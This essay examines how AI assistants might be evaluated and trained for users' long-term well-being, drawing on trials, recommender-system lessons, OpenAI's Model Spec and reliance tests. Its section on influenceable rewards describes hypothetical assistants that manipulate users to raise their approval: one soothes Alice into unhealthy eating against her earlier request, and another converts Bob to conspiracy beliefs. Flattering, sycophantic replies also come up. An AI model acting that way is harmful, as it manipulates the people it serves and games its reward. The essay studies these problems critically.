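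| Simulated users | Tests risky behaviour on a large scale without exposing anyone to it | Simulated lives become less realistic over time, can rely on stereotypes, and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly. It counts as a field study unless researchers also assign people to different assistants. A panel can show that the widower sees his sister less than he did in spring, but to find out whether the assistant is responsible, researchers would need to compare him with similar people who used a different assistant or none.

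The three designs can work in sequence. A developer could search conversation logs for signs that some users ask for reassurance more and more often. It could then test several responses on simulated users and discard any that seem dangerous. Finally, it could randomly assign willing users to the remaining responses and compare how they are doing two months later.

It would also have to decide what to measure. Psychologists have questionnaires for loneliness, well-being and confidence in one's own abilities, but each survey takes time and reminds people that they are in a study. Language models can estimate the answers from what people write, which is much cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates need careful validation, because a user who never mentions a problem may still have it. If the widower talks only about football, his messages give a model little basis for judging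 how lonely he is.

### How many people a trial needs

The effects of a change to an assistant are likely to be small, since so much else affects how people's lives go. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two groups:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the expected difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people ordinarily vary. With n people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold. A difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 requires 1,600. If a quarter of the participants drop out, researchers need to recruit more than 2,100 per group to end up with 1,600.

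Researchers need fewer participants if they measure everyone at the start, because much of the variation between people existed before the trial. That probably explains how Zhao and colleagues detected a difference of 0.1 in loneliness with only 625 people in total. Even an effect this small can matter for an assistant with millions of users, especially if most of the effect falls on a few of them.

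Suppose a change helps only the 5% of users who ask for reassurance every day, by 0.5 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.025 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 25,600 people per group to detect it. A trial that enrolled only daily askers would need 64 per group. Developers therefore have a strong reason to identify reliant users before starting a trial, which requires looking at users' histories rather than single sessions.

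### One outcome, a hundred sessions

Even a successful trial doesn't show which reply helped. Suppose each user has 100 sessions with one of two versions of an assistant, and users of the better version end up 0.1 standard deviations better off. A trial with 1,600 people per group can probably detect that difference. But if every session contributed equally, each would account for only 0.001 standard deviations, and by the same sample-size formula, detecting that would take 16 million people per group.

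Some replies matter far more than others. The Monday recommendation probably affected Marta's job search more than the edits to her CV did. But a researcher has to guess which reply mattered before testing it, and one who tests 100 harmless replies at the 5% threshold can expect about five false alarms.

Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Ratings avoid it because every reply gets its own judgement, though that judgement may be wrong. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to obtain. It suggests three ways to train an assistant for long-term outcomes, and illustrates them with the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic partner's ambiguous signals.

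The easiest method is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. A judge could check whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, encourages them to consider the other person's view and offers sympathy without simply endorsing their account. Nobody has to wait for an outcome before scoring a reply. But researchers first have to show that the behaviour leads to better outcomes for users of AI assistants, which takes the kind of study the method was meant to avoid, though only occasionally rather than for every reply. The judge would still need the user's history to know how often they had already asked for reassurance.

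A more expensive option is to train a value model, which reads part of a user's history and predicts how things will turn out. The developer needs a large set of histories with known outcomes to train it. Each reply can then earn the change in the prediction:

reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

Suppose a value model predicts a 40% chance that Marta will have a suitable job in three months. If the prediction falls to 34% after the Monday recommendation, that reply gets a reward of −0.06. If a later reply helps her ask for a Thursday interview and the prediction rises to 45%, that reply gets 0.11. The two rewards add up to 0.05, the overall rise from 40% to 45%. Under suitable conditions, adding rewards of this form to the reward for the final outcome speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best overall.

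But the developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and a poor value model can assign credit badly. Suppose the assistant asks about Marta's health and she says her arthritis has got worse. Her predicted chance of getting a job falls, so the question is penalized even though it only revealed the problem. If the predictions were accurate, these penalties would cancel out, because other users would have better news than expected. But if the value model consistently overestimates how well people are doing until they mention a problem, the assistant will learn not to ask.

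The most expensive option is to compare whole histories, preferring those that end with less regret or greater clarity over those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This doesn't require identifying the decisive reply, though it does mean following users long enough to learn how each history ended. If Marta finds work and another bookkeeper doesn't, that may be because Marta lives in a bigger city, so developers would need many similar pairs or random assignment to make the comparison fair.

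Each comparison also provides very little information for the resources it takes. Two people's six-week histories yield one judgement about which went better, while a vendor can supply tens of thousands of ratings in the same six weeks. By the time a six-month follow-up is complete, the developer may have replaced the model it studied.

Late outcomes may be more practical for choosing between versions of an assistant than for training individual replies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using long-term measures as constraints on development as well as feedback for training. For example, a developer could decline to release a version if people who had used it for two months were lonelier than people who had used the old one. That requires a large trial, but nobody has to work out how much each of 100 sessions contributed to the loneliness.

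### What recommender systems learned

Companies that recommend videos and posts have been trying for more than a decade to look beyond immediate reactions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from a workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The platforms mostly rank items by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and time spent. They also track retention, or whether users keep coming back.

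In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count how long people watched. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. In later experiments, the effect of a change reversed over time:

- YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. After three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
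- Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active.

Companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature. In both of these cases, a test that short would probably have favoured the worse option. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people's initial preference for friendly chatbots shrank over a month.

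The evidence is uneven, since some of it comes from leaked documents, company statements or workshop participants' accounts. It also concerns feeds of posts, where a platform can change the ranking for millions of people and count what they do. Even so, participants found it hard to tell which signals lead to retention. Experiments must be large and long, so companies can test only a few of the possible combinations. Existing usage data gives more precise answers, but those answers may be wrong because people who behave differently also differ in other ways.

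Many platforms also ask users directly, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Mark Zuckerberg gave a reason for this in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Platforms can also choose at random whom to survey, whereas a few very active users can dominate clicks and likes. A developer could do the same with an AI assistant, for example by asking one user in a thousand, two weeks later, what happened after they took its advice.

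Few people answer these surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that these predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve the ranking of millions of posts, but it is far too little to judge what one person needs. The questions are also about single items. When platforms asked about users' general satisfaction or well-being instead, changes to the ranking seldom affected the answers enough to detect in ordinary experiments.

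In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on what people prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to later effects. They argue that assistants can learn from recommender systems, which only partly overcame the same problem. The platforms began to consider longer-term effects, but they mostly measured long-term value by whether people kept using them, and people can keep using a product that isolates them or that they wish they could give up.

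Denton and colleagues review existing research rather than report a new experiment, and they don't claim that training on immediate preferences is the only cause of the harms they describe. One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found early gains in productivity followed by a gradual loss of expertise. A four-week trial could have recorded only the gains.

They also doubt that current research methods can supply what developers need. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to scale. Long-term changes in a person's life are difficult to attribute to anything a model did, because AI is only one of many influences. Even good evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely affects the next one's training data or goals. Mitchell and colleagues raise similar concerns, but not independently, since Remi Denton and Roma Patel worked on both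 papers.

### The people who don't answer

A follow-up can mislead even when it asks the right question of enough people. Suppose a developer gives each of two versions of an assistant to 100 people and asks them two months later whether their problem has improved. With version A, 80 people answer and 60 of them (75%) say yes. With version B, 60 people answer and 48 of them (80%) say yes, so version B seems better.

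But nobody knows whether the other 20 people with version A and 40 with version B improved. If all of them did, the totals would be 80 for A and 88 for B. If none did, they would be 60 and 48. If everyone missing from A improved and nobody missing from B did, B would be worse by 80 to 48. The more people drop out, the less the developer can conclude from the answers, and reliant users who are doing badly may be among the least likely to reply to a survey. The developer could offer a random sample of the missing people more money to answer, which would help if most of them agreed.

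To understand the answers it does get, a developer needs to know what people did between the session and the survey, but collecting that information can be intrusive. BITE keeps the browsing record on the user's own computer and asks each time whether the researchers may see the part between the conversation and the email. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, although three wanted finer control, such as sharing some web addresses but not others. The participants were volunteers, mostly students, and mainly discussed homework, so people might feel differently about sharing their browsing from the days after a conversation about debt or a divorce.

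Some of the most important information also belongs to other people. To find out whether the widower has drifted away from his sister, a developer would need to know how often they talk, but she hasn't agreed to take part.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and intrusive. They propose that developers collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They also point out that measuring engagement, the usual alternative, affects people's lives in the long run too, without anyone checking how. This is a good reason to try follow-ups, but the people who opt in may still be unrepresentative. They may, for example, already worry about how much they use the assistant.

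### When the assistant has changed the judge

Hindsight works in the television example because the customer needed 8K resolution before the conversation and still needs it when they open the box. But over months, an assistant can change what people want, and then it is unclear whose later judgement should count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. If a researcher asked her then, she would approve of everything the assistant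 had done, although it would have horrified her when she made the request.

In another of their examples, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him ten in a row brings a total of:

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

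An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions therefore converts him whenever it has more than two chances to act. Planning further ahead makes this problem worse because the assistant gains more from converting him.

Judging everything by the person's original wishes has the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. It keeps encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them. The same standard would count against an assistant that taught the student to enjoy starting her own essays, if she originally wanted only an outline.

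A developer also cannot tell good influence from bad by the pattern of approval alone. In both Bob's case and the student's, someone at first dislikes what the assistant does and is later glad of it. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can describe an influence that most people would object to or welcome, depending on the story that goes with it.

They compare eight possible definitions of what the assistant should aim for. Each one either allows influence that people would probably object to or requires so much caution that the assistant should do nothing in many situations. For example, a developer could count a change in the user as an improvement only if the user wanted it beforehand and still approves afterwards. That would protect Alice and Bob, but the assistant would get no credit for helping Charlie change his mind.

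Delayed feedback can at least reveal such changes. If the widower says in January that he wants to stay close to his sister, and in December that he is happy with one call a month, a developer with both answers knows that something has changed. His satisfaction in December can't show whether the change is good for him, but he might be able to say more if somebody showed him his January answer.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person's wishes change. A friend who knew about Alice's original request might share a burger with her once, but mention the request the third time she suggested getting one.

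## Standards written by developers and clinicians instead of ratings

A developer who relies on ratings, user feedback and follow-ups has to use reactions to infer what people need. The developer could instead write the need down as a rule, such as one requiring the assistant to explain itself whenever its advice contradicts what it told the same user before. Nobody would then have to discover from ratings that Marta needed an explanation in week 5, and anyone with both transcripts could check whether she got one.

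Rules for continuity and follow-through are easier to write than rules for reliance. One rule could require the assistant to check its notes on a user's health before recommending a time, and another could forbid it from offering a check-in that the app can't deliver. Neither requires an opinion about how Marta should live, but a rule about when to give the student an outline takes a position on what she should be able to do alone.

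### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour in the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a much more intelligent model would need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. Public rules also let people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a fault or a deliberate choice.

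The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns each rule a level of authority. Guidelines are the weakest, and a hint from the user is enough to override them. For example, if a user asks the assistant to talk like a pirate, it will also swear. Overriding a user-level rule takes an explicit request. No user or business customer can override the root-level rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law.

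In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise it as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if someone sees it as a companion. Its root-level position is surprising because OpenAI also writes that it puts as many rules as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. For example, advice to seek support during a conversation about mental health is only a user-level default.

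OpenAI wants the assistant to push back politely when a request seems to be against the user's best interests, and then to respect the user's decision. The company says it does not intend to optimise replies for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang writes that the company aims for a default personality that is warm but doesn't seek emotional bonds. She says the assistant shouldn't have a fictional backstory or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence.

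In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for instance, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Like any standard based on people's considered views, this one is hard to apply because Claude has to guess those views from what someone types in the moment.

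A comment on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post about how AI companies respond to users in distress, includes a blunter instruction: Claude should be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. The commenter objects that this could be worst for people who have no other relationships. The instruction could also work against the blind woman, who depends on her assistant all day and is better off for it.

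The assistant needs information about the user to apply even a well-chosen rule. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows someone's full situation. The Model Spec covers the model but not memory, which is part of the surrounding product. A rule could therefore specify how the assistant should treat someone who asks for reassurance every day, but give it no way to recognise that person.

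In its release notes from September 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI describes no changes about keeping advice consistent between sessions. The August revision did add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may help with promises the assistant can't keep.

### A test of emotional reliance, built with clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desired and undesired replies. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

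More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to this work and to related work on psychosis, mania and suicide. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the models' replies or gave general advice. OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance.

| Who or what judged the replies | Earlier model | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, on 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
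| An automated grader, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
| OpenAI's estimate from recent real use | The GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The clinicians' result is probably a better guide than the automated one, because OpenAI also used the taxonomies to teach the model, so the automated grader was checking how well the model had learned them. Failures fell by 94% in the automated result, from 50% to 3%, while undesired replies fell by 42% in the clinicians' result. The two drops are only loosely comparable because the earlier models differ. OpenAI gives only the relative change for the clinicians' result, so the 42% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 29%, or from 10% to about 6%.

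Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies across the mental health topics. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians would then score between 0.42 and 0.54. A developer who replaces raters with clinicians gets more relevant expertise but still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

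OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for later models. It warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable as its methods change, so a different score could result from a change in the test.

### Do these tests cover more than one session?

In OpenAI's published example of emotional reliance, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user, says it wants to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A clinician can judge that reply without knowing the user's history, because the user has stated the problem. The taxonomy helps here because an untrained rater might have preferred a reply that just returned the compliment.

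Neither the widower who talks about football every night nor the student says that they rely on the assistant. OpenAI doesn't describe any of its reliance tests as covering several sessions. It did build a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which it estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable, but each of those conversations is still one session. In cases like the widower's and the student's, the clinicians have the same problem as the raters, because their definition concerns relationships and obligations outside the chat and they can see only the chat.

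*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's broader test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test consists of 596 short conversations, each written to check one rule. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the cases, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted the rules by importance or the cases by how often they come up.

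Outside researchers also test replies to prompts. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models and used language models to judge them. Its analysis of individual rules suggested that the wording of some may be faulty, which matters because a model can follow a badly written rule perfectly.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI companionship. A language model labels each reply for behaviours that reinforce companionship, such as presenting AI as superior to people, and for behaviours that maintain boundaries, such as recommending human support. Van der Velden points out in a student thesis that the benchmark measures how a model responds to an emotional prompt and leaves out differences in users' social circumstances. Recommending human support might help the widower, but if the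 blind woman says she would be lost without her assistant, the same recommendation may send her back to waiting for a neighbour.

Some users already feel misjudged in this way. In *The Same Weights*, the blogger cindieknzz argues that an AI companion can be disability support for someone who is chronically ill. She compares it to a mobility aid, which also looks like dependence if measured only by how often a person uses it. This is one user's view of a classifier she can't inspect, and OpenAI's definition does mention harm to relationships and well-being. But frequent use and affection may be much easier to detect from messages alone than how they support the user's life.

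Developers could fix much of the problem with continuity and consistency by making the test longer. They could give the grader all of Marta's sessions up to week 5 and a rubric that requires the reply to acknowledge the earlier advice and explain what has changed. To test follow-through, they could set the date to the end of the month and check whether the assistant offers to review her results. These tests require a full record and a clear rule, but no special knowledge of what is good for Marta.

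A longer test of reliance could check whether the assistant follows a rule, such as one requiring it to point out the pattern when someone asks for reassurance for the thirtieth time. The developer would still need a trial that tracks people's lives afterwards to find out whether the rule helps them.

### Changes to the product

Some needs, such as a promised check-in, depend on a scheduler or other software around the model. The evidence for these remedies is thin.

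| Remedy | Need it serves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that users can inspect and correct | Continuity | Some companion users asked for it in interviews |
| Scheduled check-ins | Follow-through | One interviewed user had switched off unprompted messages |
| Reminders to take a break | Avoiding unhealthy reliance | OpenAI announced them without figures on their effect |
| Notice before a model is withdrawn | Consistency | A loose comparison of users' reactions to two updates |

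Inspectable memory would let Marta correct the note about her Mondays if her medicine changed. But the assistant can still fail to use a stored note, so it would help more if it showed which memories it used for each recommendation. In week 4, Marta would have seen that her illness wasn't among them.

More memory may also increase reliance. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that using systems that remember people's histories and disclosures will feel more like a relationship and deepen emotional dependence. The five-day Google DeepMind trial gives some reason to doubt this, since repeated use did more than personalisation to make people feel close to the chatbot, but the trial was too short to rule out the risk.

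Check-ins help an assistant follow through only if they concern something it promised or recommended. "How did Monday's interview go?" can do that, while "I've missed you" mostly brings people back to the app. A developer with a target for daily users has a reason to make the two hard to tell apart. Developers can also remove such hooks. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…" in one model's replies.

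The break reminder is a pop-up that appears after someone has been chatting for a while. Neither of the two buttons OpenAI gave it, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", records whether the person took a break. Because it depends on session length, the reminder also reaches the wrong people. The woman who asks for reassurance every day may need only two minutes each time and so never see it, but it could interrupt the blind woman while she is cooking.

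Notice periods for removing models have varied. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. In May it gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Nobody has shown that 90 days leaves people better off than 15, though a longer period gives them more time to save conversations and try a replacement.

Developers can also make smaller changes without warning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on some answers, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened another setting too. The release notes record this in an entry dated 4 February, so a user who noticed worse advice between those dates could not have learned from them that the assistant had changed.

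### A mode that users choose

Written rules raise the question of who may decide what is good for a user. Anderson and colleagues want users to decide. They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, and that users should have to opt in. The mode would be for matters such as relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Ordinary preference training would remain a reasonable way to improve summaries or code.

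Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. If the student asked for an outline, the concierge would write one and the collaborator might build it from her three main points. The coach might ask her to try first and remind her that she had wanted to write without help. She could still insist on the outline.

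In this mode, the assistant would watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep or dependence on it for ordinary decisions. Before suggesting outside help, it could slow down, name the pattern or ask whether the user wants a different role. Whenever it pushed back, it would give a short reason based on the user's goals or the evidence. Anderson and colleagues also want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same tests after every major update. They argue for such a mode but haven't built or tested one.

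Anderson and colleagues respond to four opposing views. Defenders of ordinary preference training think it is the right default because most people find the resulting assistants useful and pleasant, whereas an assistant that pursued their well-being could seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues answer that the default can stay, since they are asking for one additional mode. This reply holds, but it means that people who never leave the default get nothing from the proposal.

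Critics also doubt that anyone can measure long-term well-being without intruding on people's lives. The reply is that minimal data from volunteers is better than unaudited engagement figures. That is a fair argument for comparing a coach mode with the default in one large trial, but a weaker one for training on late outcomes, because however flawed engagement data is, it is still hard to tell which of a hundred replies helped.

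The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Any well-being target contains contested values, and a coach's pushback can become coercive. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, transparency and the right to override the assistant. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people. For example, few people will press a button labelled "Just agree with me" when another is labelled "Coach". Anderson and colleagues want these design choices audited too.

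Their reply answers the charge of coercion, since a user who can leave at any time is hardly being forced. It answers the charge of imposing values less well, because somebody at the company still decides what a coach should challenge. Tying every challenge to a goal the user has stated would limit that power, but then the coach couldn't object to a harmful habit the user had never mentioned.

The objection applies more strongly to existing rules, because nobody opts in to a root-level section of the Model Spec. How serious this is depends on what a rule restricts. A rule that stops the assistant from telling the widower that it understands him better than his sister does restricts the assistant's conduct, and he can still talk to it every night. A rule that makes the assistant keep urging him to phone her interferes with how he runs his life. Developers can justify the first kind of rule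 much as they would justify a rule against lying, but they should have his agreement for the second, except when he may be in danger.

Other critics argue that product design is enough, so developers can leave training alone and add features, which are faster to change and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues reply that if training still rewards immediate approval, the model's behavior will keep undermining those features, and commercial pressure may lead companies to weaken them. They don't test this directly, but it is plausible for reliance, since a break reminder does little about an assistant that flatters the user until the reminder appears. The critics are mostly right about follow-through and notice of changes, which require a scheduler and a company policy.

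### Users who wouldn't choose it

The people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to pick one. Participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering AI more, and many called it objective. Someone who finds the assistant objective has little reason to look for a mode that disagrees with them.

Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 users ask for reassurance every day. If 30% of the other users choose the coach but only 10% of these 50 do, the coach has 290 users, and five of them are daily askers. The developer could report that the coach is popular and that its users are doing well, even though 45 of the 50 people it was meant for never tried it.

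The default assistant could look for worrying patterns and offer the mode to people who show them, but it would often be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 15 in 10,000, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among those 10,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 113 people, of whom only 13 or 14 would show these signs. An offer they could decline with one click would be a minor inconvenience to the other 100, but limiting their use or telling them they have a problem would be much worse. Even an offer requires the developer to monitor patterns across everyone's sessions, including those of people who never agreed to take part.

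It also matters when the assistant asks. The student might choose the coach in the holidays and switch to the concierge at midnight before a deadline. Anderson and colleagues would let her, because she has to be able to override the mode. She could also have the option to set a rule in advance, such as delaying any switch until the next morning. That would make it harder to leave the coach when she most wants to, but she would have chosen the restriction herself.

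OpenAI doesn't depend on this kind of choice for teenagers. Principles it added to the Model Spec in December 2025 have the assistant encourage young users to involve parents or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. An adult can reasonably decline both that involvement and the coach, however often the coach is offered. Someone who does so will only ever use the default assistant, so its rules of conduct matter most for the people least likely to ask for anything better.
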